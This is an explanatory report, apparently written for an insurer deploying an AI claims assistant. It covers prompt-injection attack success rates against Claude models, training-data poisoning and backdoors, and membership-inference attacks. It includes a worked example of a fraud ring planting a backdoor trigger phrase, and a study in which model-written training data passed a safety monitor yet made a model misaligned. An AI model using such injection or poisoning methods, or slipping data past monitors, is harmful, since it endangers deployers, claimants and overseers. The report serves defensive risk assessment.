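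In Anthropic's tests, the success rate of prompt injection depended heavily on the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. Without probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker reversed the models' ranking, so a buyer who had seen only the first test might have picked Opus 5 as the safer model.

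Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but the first is weaker for a product with many customers, because an attacker who gains access to another insurer's copy of the claims assistant could practise there unobserved.

The same tests revealed a conflict between two safety measures. When one of Anthropic's classifiers judges that a request to Fable 5.1 touches on risky cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this doesn't show that it would have resisted them all, because the classifier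 may have diverted the most aggressive ones. The rerouting also means that the model named in a contract may not be the one that answers.

### Current success rates

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. Anthropic released a successor in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the table, a scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt on it succeeded. The safeguards are the probes and, in the browser test, also the action-blocking classifier.

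| Fable 5.1 test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | No successful attempts |

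In the coding test, the probes blocked more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, yet the attacker still breached nine scenarios in ten. In the browser test, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, but the attacks were easier to resist because testers had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. The result also doesn't rule out a small risk. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

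Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from different companies. The firm chose its 1,804 attacks, which cover 37 scenarios, from public competitions because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own card, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models ran without probes, and the others may have had extra safeguards.

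These scores go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, because the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A contract that promised a score would have to name the version of the benchmark.

OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists. In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The second figure matters more to an insurer that reads strangers' emails, and it implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, or about one in 35. This rate is not comparable with Gray Swan's results because the attacks differ and a success rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI released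 a newer model, GPT-6.2, in November.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the provider would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

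The formula usually overstates the risk because real attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, The Decoder reported that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict 38% for ten and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula would predict near certainty.

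The gap arises because an average hides differences between systems. Suppose half of all deployments have a 2% chance of falling to any one attempt and the other half never fall. The average is still 1%, but 200 attempts on each deployment would breach about 49% of them, rather than the 87% expected if every deployment had a 1% chance. Customers in the weaker half would face a 98% chance of a breach, so the lower overall figure offers little comfort to a customer who doesn't know which half it is in.

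The chance of at least one success matters most when a single success could do serious harm, such as a reply that exposes the files of every disability claimant. For small payments, the expected number of successes is a better guide. If each of 200 emails has a 1% chance of success, two will succeed on average, and if the payment software limits each payment to $2,000, the expected loss is at most $4,000. At that rate, an attacker would need about 30,000 emails to get the 300 false claims paid that would cost the insurer $600,000, and someone would probably notice.

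An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every susceptible agent that summarises it. No single customer would see anything unusual, but a provider that compared traffic across its customers might.

### Who can apply each defence

Only the model developer can change how a closed model ranks instructions. The developer also decides which older model answers when a safety classifier intervenes, and whether to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. A provider that runs an open model on its own machines can train that model further, so it takes on the developer's work of setting how the model ranks instructions.

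The provider controls most of the defences that limit damage. It decides whether one model both reads emails and requests payments, which files each search can reach, whether the screen loads outside images, and which actions need a person's approval. It can also add its own filters, and it should find out whether the developer's filters come with the model. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a provider that rents a model and builds a separate assistant cannot assume it gets the same protection. In the harder coding test, 12.80% of attempts succeeded with the probes and 56.87% without them.

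The insurer decides what the assistant is used for. It can leave automatic payments switched off or set a low payment limit. It can also keep medical files out of the document collection, require staff to approve replies to new claimants, and investigate when 40 nearly identical claims arrive in one morning. Except for leaving automatic payments off, most of these measures depend on what the provider has built. The insurer cannot set a payment limit if the software does not support one, or trace an attack afterwards if the software keeps no record of what the assistant read.

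## How training-data poisoning changes a model, and what can stop it

The defences against prompt injection depend on the model itself being sound when the insurer starts using it. Data poisoning can make the model unsound before then, because ordinary training on poisoned data builds the misbehaviour the attacker wants into the model's weights.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' three main aims as availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. Someone who got enough wrongly labelled claims into the insurer's records could make the fraud classifier useless. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error. For example, a dishonest garage might want the classifier to pass its own invoices and treat everyone else's normally. Backdoor poisoning creates an error that anyone who knows the trigger can cause, so members of a fraud ring could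 share the trigger.

A routine accuracy test will reveal general degradation. It will reveal the garage's special treatment only if the test data includes enough of that garage's invoices, and it will reveal a backdoor only if the test data contains the trigger, which the attacker can make as rare as they like.

Neural networks cope well with the scattered errors that staff make when they mislabel claims by accident. But Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that the same networks can learn a specific mistake from very few examples if an attacker has chosen them for that purpose.

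Early research on poisoning dealt with spam filters and other simple detectors. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) extended it to a widely used type of classifier. They trained the classifier on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, then added one mislabelled image and adjusted its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they illustrate, that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed an attacker who knew all the training data, so this was close to a worst case. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought backdoors in neural networks to prominence. Its street-sign classifier read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs.

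### A backdoor forming in the fraud classifier

Suppose a fraud ring wants the insurer's classifier to pass any claim that mentions a "pale green awning". The classifier has an input that is 1 if a claim contains that phrase and 0 if not, and the weight on this input starts at 0. Over two years the ring sends in 60 claims containing the phrase. They look suspicious in the usual ways, with new policies and round-number bills, but the sums are small and the paperwork is good. Staff pay them all and record them as honest.

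When the provider trains the classifier on these records, the program changes each weight by −η(p − y)x. Here p is the classifier's confidence that the claim is fraudulent, y is the recorded outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), x is the input, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If a planted claim has a score of 2.4 and a confidence of 0.92, and the learning rate is 0.5, the phrase's weight changes by −0.5 × (0.92 − 0) × 1, or −0.46. If nothing else changed, the claim's score would fall to 1.94 and its confidence to 0.87. The program repeats this for every planted claim and goes through the records many times, after which the weight might be −5.

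The planted claims also lower the weights on new policies and round-number bills, but hundreds of real frauds have those features too and raise the weights again. No real fraud mentions a pale green awning, so that weight stays low.

Once the classifier is in use, adding the phrase to a false claim that scores 2.4 lowers the score to −2.6 and the confidence from 0.92 to 0.07. Staff review claims above 0.8, which corresponds to a score of about 1.4. A claim containing the phrase could therefore score almost 6.4 on its other features, which would otherwise give a confidence of 0.998, and still go through without review. Claims that do not contain the phrase have an input of 0, so the −5 has no effect on them, and the provider could test the classifier on 5,000 fresh claims and find nothing wrong.

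The ring controlled the wording of its claims, but it could get the labels it needed only if the insurer's staff paid the claims. A corrupt employee with access to the records could poison the data in an afternoon.

### Where poisoned data gets in

Carlini and colleagues found two ways for an attacker to be nearly certain of getting material into a particular dataset collected from the public web. One is to buy expired domains that a dataset of captioned images links to and put up different pictures. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 out of about 400 million, for no more than $60 a year.

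To see whether so few images could do damage, Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack. They replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and left the captions alone because an attacker who bought domains could not change them. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

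The other method uses Wikipedia. Developers train on copies that its operators publish twice a month, and the copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before the software reaches it, and the published copy will keep the edit even though volunteers may soon remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on someone editing at that rate.

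They also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. That search is now several years old, and it could not have detected other poisoning methods.

Poisoning can also reach a provider through a downloaded model, because a provider that builds on one inherits whatever its publisher trained into it. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier on American traffic signs, then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The retrained model worked well on ordinary Swedish signs, but its accuracy fell by 25% on average when the backdoor's trigger was present. Providers usually check a downloaded model's accuracy on their own examples, which would not have caught this backdoor.

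The most direct way to poison a fine-tuned model is through the customer's own records. The insurer's 50,000 claims contain text from tens of thousands of people, some of whom had reason to lie. Contractors who write or label examples could also plant false ones. The insurer supplied all these records, which will matter when the parties argue about who should pay.

The last route is available when a provider keeps training a model on data collected after launch. Biggio and colleagues observed that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes the same point about classifiers retrained on data collected during use, especially when nobody checks the labels. Suppose the provider updates the fraud classifier every month and treats any paid claim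 as honest. Each false claim that gets past the classifier earns the ring money and also enters the training data as an honest example, so the next version is a little more likely to pass similar claims.

### How 250 documents affected models of every size

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If the threshold were 0.1%, an attacker would need to supply 260 million of the tokens in a 260-billion-token training set, or about 155,000 average-length documents.

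In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in the largest experiments of their kind at that time (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers). They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each combination of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

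Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage has a perplexity of 20. They gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

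With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard training data, that was:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 token in 29,000 |
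| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 1 token in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 token in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 token in 619,000 |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. The fraud classifier illustrates another part of the explanation. A record without the trigger has an input of 0 and does not change the trigger's weight, so a million more such records would not erase what the model learned from the planted ones. A language model is far more complicated, but clean text that never contains the trigger probably leaves its effect intact in a similar way.

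The result has limits. The researchers chose gibberish, a crude and fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it during training, and subtler misbehaviour might take more documents. Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The finding may not extend to every kind of training, either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on models trained from human ratings, in which a general-purpose backdoor failed to form when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

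The same study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the insurer. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. This time the triggered behaviour was dangerous, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

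They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service, as a provider might, so that a trigger made it answer in German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That would be 0.1% to 0.18% of the insurer's 50,000 claims. A different behaviour could take more or fewer poisoned examples, and the number also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The provider chooses the learning rate, but lowering it also slows the learning of everything else.

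### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, and in November 2026 Clarke and colleagues showed that it can strengthen one. Their clearest example for the insurer is a small image classifier that already recognised handwritten digits. They trained it further on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and on 500 poisoned images, which showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labelled 7. Then they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned in training, and the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The figure stayed at or below 0.3% for images without the patch.

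The likely reason is that every poisoned image labelled 7 has both a patch and the shape of a low digit, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from either. Clean images of the same digits have those shapes but not the label 7, so only the patch predicts it. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not have this effect, and the rate fell to 6.2%.

Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

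Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the strength of the effect, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500, because a name is a small part of a prompt and harder to learn as a trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula does reproduce the general pattern,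 including the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is.

These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had designed, and in some the effect depended on the training method. The insurer's records still fit the pattern well, since a few planted claims would sit among tens of thousands of genuine ones in the same format. If the provider suspected one batch and trained a trial model on it alone, it might find nothing, even though the same batch would create a backdoor in a model trained on the full set.

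### Controlling what goes into the training data

A file hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel or comma changes the code. If the maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash for each linked image, the software that downloads the images can discard any that no longer match, so an attacker who buys an expired domain gains nothing by replacing the images there. After Carlini and colleagues raised the problem, the maintainers of six large datasets added hashes.

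Hashes also reject harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized or converted to another format. A developer that enforced the hashes would have lost them all, which gives it a reason to switch the check off. A hash also can't show whether the content was already poisoned when the hash was made. It can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released, but the publisher may have trained a backdoor into it.

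A provenance record covers more because it lists where each item came from, who labelled it and when. Only the insurer can create one for its claims. If the insurer also keeps a dated copy of the 50,000 records with their hashes, both sides can later establish what the provider received and whether anyone altered it. None of this would have stopped the fraud ring, whose claims were deceptive when they arrived. But once an investigator had identified one of those claims, the provenance record would help find the rest.

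Restricting who can add data works best where somebody reviews contributions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia would catch about 90% of malicious edits if it waited a day before finalising each copy and removed edits that trusted moderators had reversed in the meantime. They put the figure at 50% for a five-minute wait. Patient attackers could still choose neglected articles or make changes that look correct to a human reader. The open web has no moderators. A developer could trust only material that appears on many independent sites, but would lose a lot of good text.

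The insurer cannot stop claimants from writing claims, but it can limit how many of those claims become training data. If it allowed no more than five records per bank account, a fraud ring that needed 60 would have to use 12 accounts. It can also hold new claims back for a year, so that more frauds come to light before the provider trains on them. It can let only a few employees change the recorded outcomes. The provider has to avoid retraining automatically on every paid claim. These measures are inexpensive, but the delay leaves the fraud classifier a year out of date, so it will miss new kinds of fraud.

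### Screening the data and searching the model

Outlier screening flags training examples that differ from the rest. It would probably catch the documents in the 250-document study, because long runs of random tokens are easy to detect. Planted claims written in normal English are harder to detect. The provider might look for phrases that appear only in claims with one label, but ordinary phrases can also fit that pattern because most claims are honest. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 60 claims picked at random will all be honest about 30% of the time.

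A better check is to train the classifier without the claims that share a phrase, then compare its scores for those claims with their labels. At an average confidence of 0.92, about 55 of the ring's 60 claims should be fraudulent, but none are labeled that way. The ring could avoid this by sending less suspicious claims, but it would need many more of them, because a planted claim with a confidence of 0.1 would move the phrase's weight by only 0.05 in one step, compared with 0.46 for the original claim.

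Screening for a shared phrase fails when the trigger is not a phrase. Souly and colleagues list published attacks that used a grammatical pattern, a writing style, punctuation or references to future events, and describe work in which a model learned to respond to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data. Screening for harmful content can also miss poison. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small model misaligned. The developer can screen its web data, and the provider and the insurer can screen the claims, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of poison they looked for.

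A provider can search the finished model for triggers instead of examining the data. This is easy in the fraud classifier, because the provider can list the weights and a rare phrase with a weight of −5 would stand out. In a language model, no single weight represents a phrase. The provider also can't try every possible trigger. Souly and colleagues used a three-word trigger in several of their tests, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences.

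Some more selective methods train another model to generate likely triggers. Others look for suspicious units inside the network and work backwards to the text that activates them, or train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. Methods that look inside a network require its weights, so for a closed language model the developer has to apply them. The insurer can only send inputs and read outputs, so it has to guess what the trigger might be. Searches for suspicious words may also miss a trigger that lies in the style or meaning of a text.

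While the system is running, the provider can take the simpler step of having software reword each claim before the classifier reads it. "Pale green awning" might become "light green canopy", which would not activate the backdoor. Rewording will not help if the trigger is an idea that remains when the words change, and it may remove details the classifier needs to spot real fraud.

### Retraining

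If someone finds a backdoor, the provider can continue training the model on clean data, which may weaken the backdoor. In one fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, enough clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another, 50 to 100 examples aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour greatly reduced it but did not remove it. Souly and colleagues could write those targeted examples because they knew what the backdoor did. A provider that only suspects a backdoor cannot do that. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier survived retraining for another country, and Souly and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

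Starting again from a clean copy is more reliable. The provider goes back to a version of the model from before the poisoning, leaves out the suspect records and repeats the training. Retraining the fraud classifier might take minutes. For the claims assistant, the provider would fine-tune the developer's original model again, which costs more but is still manageable. If the poison was in the developer's web data, only the developer can start again, and it is unlikely to repeat its initial training for one customer. The provider's practical option would be to switch to a different model.

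Restarting fails if the supposedly clean copy already contains the backdoor, or if some planted records stay in the training set. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, 50 to 90 examples were enough to create a backdoor, so a provider that removed 100 of 200 planted claims might end up with the same backdoor. The provider therefore needs to keep earlier versions of its models and know which records went into each one. The insurer can use its own files to trace the suspect claims to the people who sent them and the staff who approved them.

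## Membership inference and the protection differential privacy gives

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a copy of an insurance claim, tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The attack exploits the traces that training data leaves in a model. Poisoning also relies on these traces, but in membership inference the attacker adds nothing to the training data.

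Researchers define the attack as a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. Heads, they pick a record from the training set. Tails, they pick a fresh record from the same population.
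3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, along with its correct label.
4. The attacker can query the model and draw other records from the population, and then guesses heads or tails.

Blind guessing wins half the time, and any advantage over that comes from what the model reveals.

Membership reveals most when all the training records share a sensitive trait. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a medical study whose participants all have the same disease. Suppose the provider also trained a model on 2,000 claims that investigators had marked as suspected fraud. A former business partner with a copy of one of those claims could then learn that its author was under suspicion. Such leaks are also relevant to whether the law treats the model as personal data.

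A membership inference attacker needs the record being tested. Most strangers won't have it, but an employer, an ex-spouse, a repair garage or the other side in a lawsuit might.

### From raw confidence to likelihood ratios

The simplest attack relies on a model's loss being lower for records in its training data. A classifier that gives the correct label a confidence of p has a loss of −log p on that record, which is 0.08 at a confidence of 0.92 and 0.69 at 0.5. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold.

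Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% of the guesses were right. Many photographs are so easy that a classifier labels them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

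In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models. The attacker trains several imitations of the target model on other data, and therefore knows which records each imitation was trained on. The attacker then uses the imitations' outputs to train another network to distinguish members of the training data from non-members, and applies that network to the target's outputs. This is more refined than a single threshold, but it still does not account for how easy an individual record is to classify.

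The likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, known as LiRA, does make that allowance. For each record, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Each model's confidence p goes through the formula log(p/(1 − p)), which for the insurer's fraud classifier just gives back the score s. Within each half, the results roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs only its average and spread. The attacker then queries the real model and calculates

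Λ = (likelihood of the observed score if the record was in training) / (likelihood if it was not)

Suppose the fraud classifier is a large neural network, which can fit individual records closely. For a fraudulent claim about a stolen harp, shadow models trained with the claim give it an average score of 2.4, and those trained without it give 1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The real classifier gives 2.3, so the likelihood ratio is about 11, which is fairly strong evidence that the claim was in the training data. A second fraudulent claim is so typical that the averages are 5.1 with it and 5.0 without it. The real classifier gives 5.1, for a ratio of 1.02, which is almost no evidence that the claim was in the training data. The simple loss attack would have picked the second claim, because the classifier's confidence is 0.994 for that claim and only 0.909 for the harp claim.

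Unusual records are generally the most exposed. When Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled photographs or photographs from other collections to the training data, the attack detected them more easily than ordinary ones. At the insurer, the record of a claimant with a rare diagnosis would be easier to detect than that of a claimant with a cracked windscreen.

The attack is practical against a small classifier. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, each of which took about six minutes to train. The shadow models did not need any of the target's training records, but the attack weakened when they were trained on data from a different source than the target's. An outsider would therefore want claims much like the insurer's, so a rival insurer could mount the attack more easily than an ex-spouse, who has no such data.

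### What a positive result is worth

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. The attacker chooses the threshold, and a stricter one lowers both rates. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, the 2017 method found 0.3% and the loss attack found none. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 63.8%, 59.6% and 59.4%.

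Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both attacks are equally accurate, but if each of the insurer's 50,000 claims came from a different person, the first would expose 50 people while the second would not reliably expose anyone.

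Even a low false-positive rate does not guarantee that a positive result is right. That also depends on the prevalence, π, which is the share of candidates who really were members:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If half of 100,000 people were members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 500 people and wrongly flag 50, so about 91% of its positive results would be correct. If only one in a hundred was a member, the same attack would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 99, so about 9% of its positive results would be correct.

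In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by ten. Someone who runs a whole town's records through the fraud classifier starts from low odds, so they will mostly flag non-members. An ex-spouse who already thinks a claim quite likely exists starts from much higher odds and can end up close to certain.

Real attackers also have trouble setting the threshold. Many published tests chose it using the target model's own training records, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using shadow models alone. Against a carefully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with wide variation. Where one candidate in a hundred was a member, average precision fell from 100% under the generous conditions to about 67%. The set of records flagged at such strict thresholds also changed considerably when they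 repeated the training. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence about a named person, though it might be enough to prompt further investigation.

### Why large language models are harder to attack

A language model's loss on a document is the average of −log p over the document's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Training even one shadow copy of a large language model is very expensive, so for years researchers mostly used attacks that don't require shadow models.

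*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, early 2024) reported poor results for five membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub.

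Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. A large language model typically sees each document about once among billions of others, so no single document changes it much. Members and non-members also share text, because people quote and copy one another, which makes the two harder to distinguish. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia pages that Pythia had not trained on appeared somewhere in its training data.

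Earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUCs of about 0.8, but many of their tests were flawed. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after 2023, so an attack could do well just by detecting signs of a text's age. The insurer would make the same mistake if it compared claims from 2022, which the provider had trained on, with new ones from 2026, because repair prices alone would separate them. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, cite a check by Das and colleagues, who built classifiers that never used the target model. These classifiers beat the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks.

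Duan and colleagues' failed attacks left open whether language models really leak so little or the attacks were just weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. With ordinary training, in which the model sees each document once, the attack clearly beat guessing, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

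Commercial models are far larger than that, but size does not seem to change the results much. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and public training data. They matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. The best attacks averaged 0.68. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

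Banaei and colleagues ran the best-controlled test. They repeated one official stage of OLMo 2's training, on 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some documents with their own. They chose these by coin flip, taking one from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They could then compare their model with the officially released one, which was trained the same way but without the documents they added. A real attacker has no such model for comparison, so the results are close to the best anyone could achieve by this method.

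For new documents that the model was trained on once, comparison with the twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the comparison identified 3.8% of the members, meaning the documents that were in the training data. A positive result would then be right 17% of the time if 5% of the candidates were members, and less than 1% of the time if 0.2% were. Attacks that used no second model had AUCs within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

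Two further results from this experiment suggest more risk to the insurer than that average does. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they identified 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Insurance claims are short and formulaic, so they may behave more like the posts. The researchers could also combine evidence across documents. They needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on a group of documents.

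A customer such as the insurer could use this second result to test whether a provider had trained on its data without permission. The insurer would compare a batch of claims it had given the provider with similar claims it had never handed over. It would also need a reference model close to the provider's. When the reference was an older published version of OLMo 2, the number of pairs needed rose from 13 to 87. For a closed model, the insurer may have no suitable reference.

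### Why fine-tuned models leak more

The low figures for language models come mostly from data that appears once among billions of training documents. Fine-tuning uses far fewer records, often repeats them several times, and comes last, so later training does not overwrite its traces.

Hayes and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on about 524,000 examples. The membership inference attack's AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass through the data to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it was close to 1 after 13. The numbers may not carry over exactly to a model that wasn't trained from scratch, but the insurer's 50,000 claims are only a tenth as many examples.

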